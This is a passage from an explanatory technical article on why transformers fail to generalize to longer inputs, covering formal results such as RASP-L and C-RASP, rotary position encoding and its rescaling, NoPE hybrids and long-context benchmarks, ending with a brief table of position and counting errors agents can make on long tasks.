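Some failures come from position values that the model never trained on. A learned position table has no trained rows beyond the longest training example. Researchers often start each training example at a random place in the table so every row gets trained. But this doesn't change the distance between matching digits, which are further apart in a longer problem than they ever were in training.

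A model can also learn a shortcut tied to absolute position. If every training sum has 20-digit numbers and each digit is one token, the last digits of the two numbers are always at positions 20 and 41. A head that always attends to those positions finds the right digits in training but fails on 21-digit numbers, whose last digits are at positions 21 and 43. Varying the training lengths rules out this shortcut, but the model could still learn a separate rule for each length.

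For other tasks, there may be no simple set of weights that works at every length. A model can then fit all the training lengths with a solution that fails on longer ones.

### The RASP-L conjecture

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks a model will extend to longer inputs. It uses RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, the programming language Weiss and colleagues built from transformer operations. A RASP-L program has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

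Zhou et al. (2023) conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if one program solves the task at every length, that program is short in RASP-L, and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on longer inputs.

Their experiments fit this. Models learned to write out the numbers between two endpoints, such as 2 and 5, from sequences of up to 50 numbers, and were almost perfect on sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize at all. Models trained to find the most common symbol in strings of up to 10 symbols had a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60. Addition and parity (whether a string contains an even number of ones) have no simple RASP-L program, and accuracy on them was no better than chance once the inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

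The conjecture is about what models can do, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that trained weights resemble the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that the existence of a short program may not make a solution easy to learn, because a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together.

### Majority, parity and C-RASP

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves a version of the conjecture using a related language called C-RASP. At each token, a C-RASP program can count the tokens so far that meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. It can use position only through patterns that repeat with a fixed period and offsets of up to a fixed number of tokens.

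Majority, which asks whether a string has more a's than b's, takes a single comparison. A head that attends evenly to $n$ tokens, with a value of $+1$ for each a and $-1$ for each b, outputs

$$\frac{\#a - \#b}{n} .$$

The sign gives the answer for 5 tokens or 500, so the same weights work at every length until numerical precision runs out.

For parity, a program could check whether the number of 1s is 0, 2, 4 and so on. With 26 checks it would cover strings with up to 50 1s, but a string with 52 would need another check. The framework includes a proof that no C-RASP program decides parity at every length. One more symbol can change the answer for majority only when the two counts are nearly equal, whereas every additional 1 reverses the answer for parity. Checking whether the whole string has even length is easier, because position vectors that repeat every two tokens give the answer at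 the last token. These vectors don't help with parity, since the 1s can be anywhere in the string.

The theorem concerns an idealised learner that, for each context length $n$, considers the transformers that are right on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. It picks one that is almost as simple as possible, by a measure that penalises layers, heads, precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every $n$ beyond some length $N_0$, the chosen transformer is also right on every input of up to $n$ tokens. This holds because the penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and once $n is large enough, each wrong one fails on some input of up to $n/2$ tokens and is ruled out.

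Real training uses a sample of inputs and gradient descent, which may not find the simplest solution. The theorem covers only models with learned position tables or no position signal, and it doesn't specify how large $N_0$ is. It also doesn't prove that models must fail on tasks without a program. For those tasks, the learner's solutions must become more complex as the inputs get longer, for example by using more layers or larger weights.

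In experiments on 17 simple formal languages, models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens generalized to strings of 101 to 150 tokens for the 13 languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. The researchers chose each model's settings partly by how well it did on strings of up to 100 tokens, so the results show what training can achieve rather than what it usually does. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split across random seeds, with training strings of up to 200 tokens and test strings of up to 500. An extension called C\*-RASP covers vocabularies that grow with the inputs. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), the guarantee for C\*-RASP also assumes an idealised learner.

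### Copying with and without repeats

A model can copy a string such as "a c d b" with the induction circuit, by writing whichever token followed the current one in the original. This works at any length as long as no token repeats. Zhou and colleagues' models learned this procedure from strings of up to 40 tokens and copied 50-token strings perfectly.

The method fails on "a b a a b". Suppose the model has just written the third letter, "a". In the original string, "a" is followed by "b" twice and by "a" once, so the circuit favours "b", but the correct next letter is "a". The model could use position instead, because in a string of $n$ letters the next letter to copy is always $n$ tokens back. But this offset changes with the string's length, and training on strings of up to 40 letters never requires an offset of 50. Models trained on strings made from only two symbols failed on longer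 strings.

The C-RASP framework shows that the problem extends beyond this circuit. In any solution the framework covers, processing the second half of a $2N$-token input requires at most $C\log N$ bits of information from the first half, where $C$ is fixed. A random string of $N$ letters from a two-letter alphabet contains $N$ bits, so a long enough string can't be copied this way. The same argument rules out a single solution that adds numbers of every length.

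### How long training examples need to be

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to work out the missing $N_0$. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds for one- and two-layer models. They show that for any long input there is a shorter one on which both the target and the learned model behave almost the same. If the two agree on all the shorter inputs, they must nearly agree on the long one. For one layer, once the inputs are long enough for attention to settle on the best-matching tokens, the bound grows as

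$$\frac{L^2\,\Delta^7\,|\Sigma|^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where $L$ measures the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the period of the position signal, $|\Sigma|$ is the vocabulary size, $\tau$ is the largest offset and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. Halving the allowed error makes the bound four times as long, and doubling the period makes it 128 times as long. These are upper limits, so training may need far less. In their experiments, the error levelled off as test inputs got longer, and it levelled off lower after training on longer inputs.

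No formula can give a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general. Yang and colleagues prove this for programs with only two layers of counting. They encode equations with whole-number unknowns as programs that accept a string only if its letter counts solve the equation. If we could compute a sufficient training length, we could find out whether the equation has a solution by checking every string up to that length, but no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

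This is a worst-case result, and simple tasks such as majority may need only short examples. For transformers with fixed precision, Yang and colleagues do find a bound, which grows exponentially with the size of the program, and some programs need examples that long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that the missing bound seems at odds with experiments in which transformers generalize rather quickly. It gives a polynomial bound on the length of strings in compressed form, but a short compressed string can stand for a very long one.

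Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how to divide a training budget between more examples and longer ones. They compare the learned model with the target using a machine that can only move forward through a series of states, with at most $C$ moves. With an alphabet of $s$ letters, each random letter causes a move with probability at least $1/s$ until the machine reaches a final state. A random string of $K$ letters therefore takes it to a final state with probability at least

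$$a_C(K) = \Pr\!\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big),$$

the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries. After training on $N$ strings, the bound on the error at longer lengths is proportional to $1/(N\,a_C(K))$.

With two letters and $C = 10$, the probability is 1/1,024 for strings of 10 letters and 0.59 for strings of 20. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600 and the total number of training tokens by a factor of about 300. Doubling it again to 40 letters saves only about 40% of the strings, so the total number of tokens rises.

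Small models trained in the ordinary way showed the same pattern when Henry and colleagues tested them on strings five times the training length. Task complexity affected how much data the models needed, but their size made little difference. The constants in the formula are too large to give realistic numbers, and the theory leaves out position signals. It also covers only fixed-precision transformers, which can't determine whether one symbol makes up more than half of a string at every length, so it has little bearing on open-ended counting.

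### Changing the position signal

Earlier work tried to solve this problem by changing how models encode position. Kazemnejad and colleagues, in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. For most tasks, they trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. All five position schemes did almost perfectly at the trained lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE did as well as or better than the best explicit scheme, T5's relative bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score depending on distance. All distances above a threshold share one number, so longer inputs don't involve untrained numbers. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and sine-wave and rotary embeddings did poorly.

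Later results limit what one can conclude from this ranking. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) compares a NoPE model of 1.1 billion parameters with a rotary one, both trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length, the NoPE model had a smaller error but still failed. The C-RASP experiments show that models with learned position tables can handle three times the training length on suitable tasks if training uses random starting positions.

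Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, randomize every position rather than only the starting one. For a text of five tokens, they might draw the numbers 3, 17, 18, 40 and 92 from a wide range and use them, in order, as positions. The model then trains on large position values and large gaps without reading long texts. In one task, they trained a model this way on sequences of up to 40 tokens and an ordinary model on sequences of up to 500. The model with randomized positions reached high accuracy on lengths of 41 to 500 much sooner, partly because it ran 168 training steps per second, compared with 22 for the ordinary model.

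Random gaps keep the order of the tokens but hide how many tokens lie between two positions. That may be why they worked much worse than a random start for counting in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024). In a newer version, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw random decimal values instead of whole numbers (*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*). Their method works with sine waves, rotary embeddings and ALiBi, and they report better results on longer inputs and on common-sense questions.

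When a model adds numbers, a digit's place in its number matters more than its position in the text. McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, add an embedding for each digit's place, so the tens digits of both numbers get the same added embedding. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, also use the structure of the task to assign positions. A model trained on 20-digit numbers would still have no training on the 57th place, so the numbering of places also needs to start at random values during training.

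Zhou and colleagues put the same information into the text. They write 54 + 37 as "a5b4 + a3b7" and the answer in reverse, as "b1a9". The model finds the digits it needs by matching the earlier "b" or "a", as in copying unique tokens. The reversed order lets it pass each carry to the next digit as it writes. After training on sums of more than 40 digits, most models added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. With the answer in the usual order, models failed on these long carries until training included more of them.

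### Counting past fifty

Chang and Bisk tested whether a model trained to count to 50 can count to 100. The model reads a string such as "a a a" and has to output the running count at every token, in this case 1, 2, 3. In Zhou and colleagues' task, the model writes out the numbers between two endpoints, so it can work out the next number from the last one written and doesn't have to count anything.

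One study trained transformers with one to four layers on counts of up to 50 and tested them on 51 to 100. With position encoded by sine waves or a learned table, the models were perfect up to 50 but got every larger count wrong. Adding the sequence 1 to 100 to the training data did not help, although it taught the models that 51 follows 50.

With rotary embeddings or no position signal, the models scored only 2% even at the trained lengths. That is one right answer in 50, as expected if they gave the same answer at every token. They would do so because the values that attention averages are identical, and neither scheme changes them.

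In easier versions, the models also trained on counting a second symbol, "b", up to 100, and some inputs began with a number from which to continue counting. The table gives the best accuracy of five runs on 51 to 100 a's:

| Task | Layers | NoPE | Sine waves | Learned table | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a's | 2 or 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also train on b's up to 100 | 4 | 100% | 72% | 69% | 100% |
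| b's and a starting number | 1 | 4% | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| b's and a starting number | 2 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 79% |

The versions with b's test whether a model can apply a count it already knows to a new symbol, not whether it can continue past its longest count. Without the b's, some four-layer transformers succeeded when the input gave a starting number, but different forms of counting needed different position schemes. Older recurrent networks, including LSTMs, succeeded on every task. They update one state at each token, so they can add one as many times as the input requires. Newer recurrent designs, which process tokens in parallel during training, did worse.

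A transformer can also repeat a step if it writes down intermediate results. Zhou and colleagues had models write the running parity after each 1 in the input, and most models whose training inputs ran past 35 tokens were perfect on inputs of 50. The format of the written steps matters, and those used for finding the most common symbol made models worse at that task. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, instead run the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs, which improved results on copying, parity and addition.

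### Learning length from a related task

A model may be able to solve longer problems without training on long examples of the same task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small rotary models to add numbers of up to 16 digits. At the same time, the models learned two related tasks, adding each pair of digits without carrying and marking where carries occur, on numbers of up to 32 digits. In the best runs, these models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, whereas models trained on addition alone failed soon after 16. Addition did not improve when the longer task was only to copy the first number, so seeing longer inputs was not enough.

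The improvement mostly stopped at the length of the related task, and it varied a lot between random seeds and even during training. It was strongest when the two training lengths were within a factor of two of each other. Rotary models benefited more than NoPE models, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues ranked NoPE above rotary. As the improvement grew, the two tasks usually came to depend on the same attention heads, but this correlation doesn't show that sharing heads caused the improvement.

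Pretraining on ordinary text seems to help in a similar way. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, on short addition and maze problems. Later checkpoints generalized to longer problems than earlier checkpoints, although the model could do neither task before fine-tuning.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments use a small model trained from scratch on one task. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same limits hold for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even when characters repeated. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it concerns solutions that work at every length, and the models had surely seen longer texts in training.

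The models made errors on longer passages, when researchers had them copy paragraphs of scrambled placeholder Latin about 500 tokens long. In copies close to the right length, almost every error began after a token that appeared elsewhere in the paragraph with different tokens following it. The induction circuit can't determine which of those tokens should come next. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, plausibly because the meaning of the text helps determine the next token.

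The theory did not fully predict which tasks were hard for the pretrained models. They were better at naming the token after a given one than the token before it, although C-RASP treats the two as equally difficult. They also had difficulty naming the token next to the first occurrence of a repeated token. This should be easier than using the last occurrence, because at each position the model can compute whether the token has appeared before but not whether it will appear again.

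After fine-tuning, the results matched the theory. Veitsman and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. It was perfect on the six tasks that have C-RASP programs, including those that use the first occurrence, but its accuracy fell on the four tasks that have no such program. The gap in accuracy between naming the next token and naming the previous one largely disappeared, so the gap came from pretraining rather than the architecture.

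This is good evidence that pretraining doesn't remove the limits, but it comes from fine-tuning one model with a learned position table. Most large models use rotary embeddings, for which the match with C-RASP is only an experimental finding. We also rarely know which lengths are new to a model pretrained on very long texts. If its training included 100-digit sums, getting them right is not length generalization, and its procedure may fail only on problems longer than most users will give it.

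## How position information degrades in long texts

A longer text can make a model's answer worse even if the problem takes no more steps to solve. A model trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens can break down completely at 8,192, because its rotary embeddings produce angles that never came up in training. Models also get worse as texts grow within the training length, usually more gradually. New angles can't explain this decline, because all the angles at those lengths came up in training.

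### Past the trained window

In a head with 64 rotary pairs and a base of 10,000, trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, the fast pairs go through every angle many times during training, but the slowest pair turns by only 27 degrees over the whole text. If its query and key arrows start aligned, their contribution to the score never falls below 89% of its starting value. In a text of 16,384 tokens, the same pair turns by up to 108 degrees, and its contribution can become negative.

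*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects these unfamiliar angles to the attention sink. In a typical head of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B or OLMo 7B, the keys cluster around one direction and the queries around another that points away from it, so an ordinary key gets a negative score. The first token's key is very short, so its score is close to zero. That is higher than the other scores, so the first token gets the most attention.

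If the first token scores 0 and 8,000 ordinary tokens score −12 each, the first token gets 95% of the attention. Past the training length, further rotation spreads out the two clusters until they overlap, and some ordinary tokens get positive scores by accident. If 20 of them reach a score of 1, the first token's share drops below 2%, and the head mixes in information from tokens unrelated to the query.

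In Llama 3, which was trained on texts of 8,000 tokens, the sink's share of attention varied but stayed stable up to that length, then fell sharply towards zero. Without the rotation, the share stayed roughly constant at every length, so the rotation weakens the sink. It is less certain that losing the sink ruins the output, because Wertheimer and colleagues did not restore the sink's attention in a long text and check whether the model recovered.

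### Rescaling the angles

The simplest repair, position interpolation, slows every rotation so that the longer text fits into the range of angles from training. If the new text is $s$ times as long, each frequency becomes $\omega/s$. YaRN, a popular refinement, slows the pairs by different amounts:

$$\omega' = \Big(\frac{1-\kappa}{s} + \kappa\Big)\,\omega ,$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 for the fastest pairs, 0 for the slowest, and in between for the rest. It also adjusts how sharply the softmax favours high scores. For the head above, extending the window from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens means $s = 4$:

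| Method | Fastest pair, one token back | Slowest pair, 4,096 tokens back | Slowest pair, 16,384 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 57° | 27° | 108° |
| Position interpolation | 14° | 7° | 27° |
| YaRN | 57° | 7° | 27° |

Position interpolation distorts short distances. The simple previous-token head described earlier turns its keys forward by one radian (57 degrees), the angle the fastest pair rotates per token. After interpolation, one radian corresponds to four tokens, so a head using only that pair would attend four tokens back. YaRN avoids this by leaving the fast pairs unchanged.

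Neither method leaves the slow pairs unchanged. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue that no rescaling method can. To keep a slow pair within its trained range, the method has to slow its rotation by at least a factor of $s$. But heads use these pairs to match content, and a relevant token 4,096 places back is now rotated by 7 degrees instead of 27. In a small Qwen model, YaRN hardly changed the average attention of a positional head but shifted a content head's attention between tokens around the target.

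In tests at up to twice the training length, a model with YaRN kept a low perplexity but could not retrieve facts from far back, much like a model that discarded the text outside its original window. Perplexity can stay low despite this failure because nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) reports the same mismatch between perplexity and retrieval when the rotary base is too small for the window.

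Other results are kinder to rescaling. Wertheimer and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on texts of 4,000 tokens and scored them on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks such as finding an inserted fact and counting words. With YaRN, the model kept about three quarters of its score at four times the training length:

| Position scheme | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
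| Ordinary rotary | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary rotary with YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 |
| Ordinary rotation on half the dimensions | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Fast rotation on all dimensions | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Fast rotation on half the dimensions | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 |
| The same, with sharper attention in longer texts | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 |

The last two rows show RoPE-ID, the paper's own design. Its slowest rotating pair makes two full turns within the training length, so a longer text brings no new angles, and the dimensions that don't rotate keep the keys and queries apart. Neither change works alone, which supports the overlapping-clusters explanation. But at 16,000 tokens, more than half of RoPE-ID's score depends on sharpening the attention, because a longer text has more irrelevant tokens sharing the softmax even when the clusters are preserved.

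The dispute may partly be about what the longer text contains. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, who studied how training data shapes rotary frequencies, find that slowing the rotations helps when long-range patterns are stretched versions of short-range ones. Natural language is roughly like this. If a relevant fact stays the same number of tokens away however long the text gets, slowing the rotations only makes its position less precise. Researchers also keep finding better rescaling rules. *MrRoPE* (Tian et al., 2026) kept recall above 85% on a retrieval test at 128,000 tokens without further training.

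Developers who have the budget for more training usually raise the rotary base and continue training with a longer window. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model this way, first with a base of 10,000 and windows of 2,048 tokens, then with a base of 500,000 and windows of 128,000. On average, this worked better than using either base throughout. The longer windows contained only short documents packed together, but the model learned to imitate the output probabilities of Llama 4 Scout, which can handle long texts. It retrieved information from long texts better than a model trained on the same documents without this teacher.

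### Leaving out the rotations

If rotary angles cause the failure, a model could do without them over long distances. Many recent models omit them in at least some layers. Llama 4 Scout alternates rotary layers with NoPE layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that handle up to a million tokens. Their attention layers have no rotary embeddings because their other layers, a recurrent design called Mamba, already process tokens in order. Kimi K3 also has a million-token window, and it has no explicit position signal. Most of its layers carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text, and a gate gradually erases old content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that the report on Kimi K3 gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of the model's attention.

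Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, tested such mixtures in models they trained on 4,000-token texts. For longer texts, they limited the rotary layers to the nearest 4,000 tokens, so these layers never handled distances longer than those in training.

The NoPE layers can attend to the whole text because they have no rotation angles to go out of range, but their attention spreads more evenly as the text grows. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply these layers' attention scores by the logarithm of the text length, with the training length as the base. With a training length of 4,096 tokens, the factor for a text four times as long is 14/12, or about 1.17. Together, the two changes worked much better on long texts than a common method of rescaling the rotations, and neither needed further training.

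In tests of different proportions, a ratio of three rotary heads to one NoPE head usually worked best, so adding more NoPE heads does not always help. The best design also depends on later training. Hybrids whose local layers attend to only 128 tokens initially did best on texts longer than those in training, but hybrids with layers that carry a running summary overtook them after further training on 32,000-token texts. Liu and colleagues think a short window makes it too easy for the model to keep relying on nearby text.

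In DroPE, Gelberg and colleagues instead train a rotary model, remove the rotations from every layer, and train it briefly again at the original length. They start with rotations because these make positions differ from the first training step. A new NoPE model has nearly identical token vectors, so its attention is almost even and training changes its queries and keys very slowly.

A half-billion-parameter model trained with DroPE, using 14 billion tokens with rotations and then 2 billion without, matched the perplexity of a model that kept its rotations throughout. At twice the training length, it found between 23% and 42% of the target facts on three retrieval tasks, while the unmodified rotary model found none. On the task of finding the fact for one specified key, DroPE scored 41.6%, compared with 36.2% for a model trained without position encoding from the start (NoPE) and 0.5% for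 the rescaling method YaRN. DroPE also raised Llama 2 7B's average score on three long-text tasks from 20.0 to 26.1, while the best rescaling method reached 21.9. The scores are still low despite these clear gains.

Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours, can also supply the local order that NoPE lacks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) finds that NoPE models with these layers compete with rotary ones. *Key-Value Means* (2026) suggests that NoPE models may still extrapolate poorly in some respects, partly because they can come to rely on the absolute positions they infer from the causal mask. In its retrieval tests, however, NoPE usually did better than rotating half the dimensions at lengths far beyond the training length, though it did worse within that length.

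### What rotation does inside the window

Longer training makes the angles familiar, but rotary attention can still become unreliable. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that as the text grows, rotary attention stops favouring near positions over much more distant ones. It also stops ranking tokens consistently, so a key that scores higher than another at one distance may score lower at a different distance. The chance of each failure approaches 50%.

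To get a sense of why, compare two keys for the same query and look at the difference between their scores. The slow pairs contribute a nearly constant advantage $\mu$ to the better key. The fast pairs turn so often that, over a long range of distances, their combined contribution looks like random noise around zero. If fast pair $r$ contributes a wave of height $A_r$, the chance that the worse key wins is roughly

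$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac12\sum_{r\ \text{fast}} A_r^2 .$$

With $\mu = 2$, this chance is 2.3% when $\sigma = 1$ and 31% when $\sigma = 4$. As the text gets longer, more of the slow pairs complete full turns and become part of the noise. In the limit, no constant advantage remains and the chance is 50%.

A larger base delays this. With 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, every pair completes at least one turn within 131,072 tokens, but 15 of them don't if the base is 500,000. However, slower rotation also changes the score less from one position to the next. If all the pairs had arrows of equal length, raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 would reduce the typical change between adjacent positions by about 14%. Du and colleagues prove that no choice of base preserves both abilities as the text grows.

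The proof depends on the text's length, not its content, but it also relies on assumptions about queries and keys. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) point out in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that earlier theories, including this one, assume particular distributions or similar magnitudes across the frequencies. But trained heads often concentrate on a few frequencies. The slowest pair in Llama 3 turns only about 18 degrees over 131,072 tokens, so a head that relied on it alone could keep a stable preference over that whole window.

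Wu and colleagues allow each frequency to have its own strength. They define a head's sensitivity to position as

$$g(m) = \frac{|S(m+1)-S(m)|}{\sqrt{\sum_r A_r^2}} ,$$

where $S(m)$ is the score at distance $m$ and $A_r$ is the height of pair $r$'s wave in that score. Strong fast pairs raise $g$, which helps the head tell neighbouring positions apart, but they also add noise to the comparison between tokens. For a fixed comparison, and for chosen limits on how often the preference may reverse and how small $g$ may get, there is a text length beyond which the head can't satisfy both limits.

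They then measured both weaknesses in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources. They kept the queries and keys from an ordinary run, changed only the distance between them, and recalculated the scores. Reasoning tasks mostly ranked as more vulnerable to reversed preferences, and retrieval tasks with several keys as more vulnerable to blurred positions. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.66. The main difference was in three tasks that involve finding the item next to a target, which ranked in the top three for Qwen but between 34th and 38th for Llama. The ranks are relative, so a high rank doesn't show that the weakness is severe.

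Wu and colleagues weakened the fast pairs in selected heads, or stopped them rotating, for the half of the settings most vulnerable to reversals. They strengthened the fast pairs for the other half. This raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen and 25 in Llama without any training. But each of these gains comes from trying several strengths and keeping the one that worked best on the same examples used to measure the gain. Even with that advantage, about a third of the settings did not improve. A fair test would choose the strength on one set of examples and measure the gain on another.

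Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, give evidence that fast rotation helps little over long distances. In the three language models they tested, the dimensions that rotate through a wide range of angles did not help the models answer questions about long texts.

### From one head to a whole model

Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns a single head in a single layer, with a fixed query and fixed keys, so its limit doesn't automatically apply to the whole model. A model can use fast pairs to find neighbours in some heads and slow pairs to match content in others. Later layers can also adjust their queries and keys using absolute position, which the causal mask lets into the residual stream.

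Du and colleagues report that adding heads and layers was not enough to overcome the limits in the models they tested, but this doesn't prove that every transformer has the same limits. The argument applies only partly to hybrids, because their NoPE layers apply no rotation.

Mistakes on long lists are also hard to attribute to a rotary limit, because models make similar mistakes on very short ones. According to *The Position Curse*, Claude Opus 4.6 usually misidentified the second-to-last line of a two-line code snippet. Such a snippet is far too short for fast pairs to drown out slow ones. Across open and closed models, counting backwards from a reference point was much harder than counting forwards. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) also finds failures well inside the context window. It attributes them to position encodings that favour copying by matching nearby text over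 locating the right position. Matching nearby text fails when passages repeat.

### The start, the middle and the end

A fact's position in a text can affect how well a model uses it as much as the text's length does. Liu, Lin and colleagues first reported this in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), for models including GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3. The models answered questions using a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. They did best when that document was near the start or end of the set.

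The causal mask could explain the advantage of the start, because information from early tokens has more routes to the last token. Suppose two layers spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens, ignoring the residual connection. In a text of $n$ tokens, the weight of token $j$ in the final vector is

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac1k .$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, the first token has about 11 times the weight of the 500th. The last token has almost no weight, so the advantage of tokens near the end must come from something else, such as attention heads that favour nearby tokens.

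Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, repeated the test with newer models. With 100 passages, or about 16,000 tokens, accuracy depended on where the relevant passage was:

| Model | Start | 20% in | Middle | 80% in | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.9% | 50.9% | 53.1% | 51.9% | 56.6% |

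Llama does not show the original U-shaped pattern, since its accuracy is lowest at the start. Qwen does, but its accuracy varies by only six points across positions, and its results at the two ends differed by about three points between random samples of questions.

Zehle and Aßenmacher also added 10,000 to the position numbers of everything after the middle passage, including the question, without adding any text. Llama's accuracy rose to 50–53% wherever the relevant passage was. The causal mask did not change, so the rotary positions must have caused much of the bias. Simple fading with distance can't explain the result, because the model used the early passages better even though they were now further from the question. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, so its smaller bias may have a different cause.

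Both models date from 2024. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, also become less reliable as the input grows. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in this finding. Neither study tests the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the start-and-end pattern remains in them.

### Length without distraction

Long texts usually contain more distracting material, so it is hard to isolate the effect of length. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, in *Same Task, More Tokens*, padded reasoning problems with extra text and found that performance declined at lengths far below the models' maximum input. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, used stricter controls. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding, put the necessary information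 first and the question last, and inserted padding between them.

They first checked whether the model could still find the information by asking it to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than without the padding. The model recited and solved the problems in separate runs, so the recitation doesn't show that it retrieves all of the information while working out an answer.

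The researchers then replaced the essays with spaces, and finally hid the padding from attention altogether. In this last version the model attends to exactly the same tokens as in the short problem, and only their positions differ. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 hidden tokens:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | −50.0 | −34.0 |
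| Arithmetic word problems | −19.6 | −15.1 |
| General knowledge | −21.1 | −11.8 |
| Coding | −50.0 | −7.9 |

The model had nothing to distract it, so distraction can't explain these losses. But an empty gap of 30,000 positions is unlike anything in ordinary training, which may be why Llama lost 50 points on coding with hidden padding and only 19.4 with visible spaces.

In another version, the spaces came before the information. The information stood right next to the question, as in the short problem, but many more tokens competed for attention. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Hidden padding also lowers accuracy, though it adds only distance and no tokens that compete for attention. "Length alone" therefore covers at least two effects, greater distance and more competing tokens, each of which is harmful by itself.

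Larger models from the same period were much more robust. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the listed numbers perfectly. GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic word problems, while Gemini gained 6.

The proposed remedy shortens the text by having the model first recite the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. On word problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER. The method depends on an accurate recitation, because the second prompt omits anything the model failed to copy.

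## What position and counting errors do to agents on long tasks

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with a program. The program carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the model's context. Suppose a user tells an agent "Ask me before you delete anything", and later asks it to update a setting in 60 files and remove the obsolete ones. The agent then needs position, order and counting in at least four places:

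| What the agent has to know | Ability | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Which line of a file to change | Position | It changes the wrong one of two identical settings |
| Which instruction or value is current | Order | It treats the later request as cancelling the earlier rule |
| Whether it has handled every file | Counting | It stops after 58 files and reports 60 |
| How many steps or tokens are left | Counting down | It runs out of room at file 45 |

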